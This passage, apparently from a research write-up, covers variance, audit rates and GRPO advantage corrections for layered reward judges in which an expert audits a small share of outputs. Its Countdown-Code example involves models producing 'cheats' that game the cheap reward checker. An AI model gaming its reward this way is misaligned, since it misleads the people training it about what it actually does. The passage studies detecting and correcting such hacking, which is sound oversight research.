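Suppose all three judges give +1 or −1. The middle judge checks 20% of outputs and disagrees with the cheap judge on 10%, while the expert checks 1% and disagrees with the middle judge on 1%. The average variance is 0.1 × 4 × 4 + 0.01 × 4 × 99, or about 5.6. Without the middle judge, if the expert disagreed with the cheap judge on 10% of outputs, the expert would have to audit about 6.7% of them to reach the same variance. Per 1,000 outputs, roughly 208 middle checks replace 57 expert audits, so adding the middle judge saves money if a middle check costs less than about a quarter of an expert audit. The expert's corrections are still divided by 1%, so the largest rewards are less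 common but just as large, and a clip must still leave room for them.

### Correcting advantages instead of rewards

In GRPO, the designer can apply the expert's correction after the algorithm has turned rewards into advantages. This is the scaled group correction in Li and colleagues' comparison, which they take from a 2026 blog post by Nazmus Sakib and colleagues. For each group, the code computes the advantages A from the cheap rewards. With probability q, the expert audits the whole group, and the code also computes the advantages A* that the audited rewards would give. The corrected advantage is

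A + Z(A* − A)/q,

where Z is 1 for an audited group and 0 otherwise. Since Z/q has mean 1, the average is A*, the advantage under full auditing. This holds even if both sets of advantages include division by the group's standard deviation, because that division takes place before the random draw enters the formula. The trainer must not divide by the standard deviation again afterwards.

The method avoids a reward clip because every reward in the calculation has its ordinary size, but it can still produce large advantages. In a Countdown-Code group with four cheats and four honest failures, for example, each cheat has an advantage of +0.94 before the audit, and full auditing would change it to −0.94. At an audit rate of 28%, the corrected advantage in an audited group is −5.75 for each cheat and +5.75 for each honest failure. At a 1% rate, the values would be about −186 and +186. A limit on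 advantages or on gradient size could still cut them.

The variance for each answer is (A* − A)²(1 − q)/q, where q is the audit rate and A* − A is the change an audit would make, so auditing the groups with the largest changes more often can reduce the noise without adding bias. Li and colleagues tested this by auditing groups with few passing answers more often, with a minimum rate of 10%, and dividing each correction by the group's own rate. Accuracy on new Countdown-Code problems was 6.8 points higher than with equal audit rates and 1.2 points lower than with the biased scheme. This was a single run with 1,498 audits during training, but the researchers also used another 5,250 checked answers to help choose the audit rates, which might be too expensive when experts do the checking.
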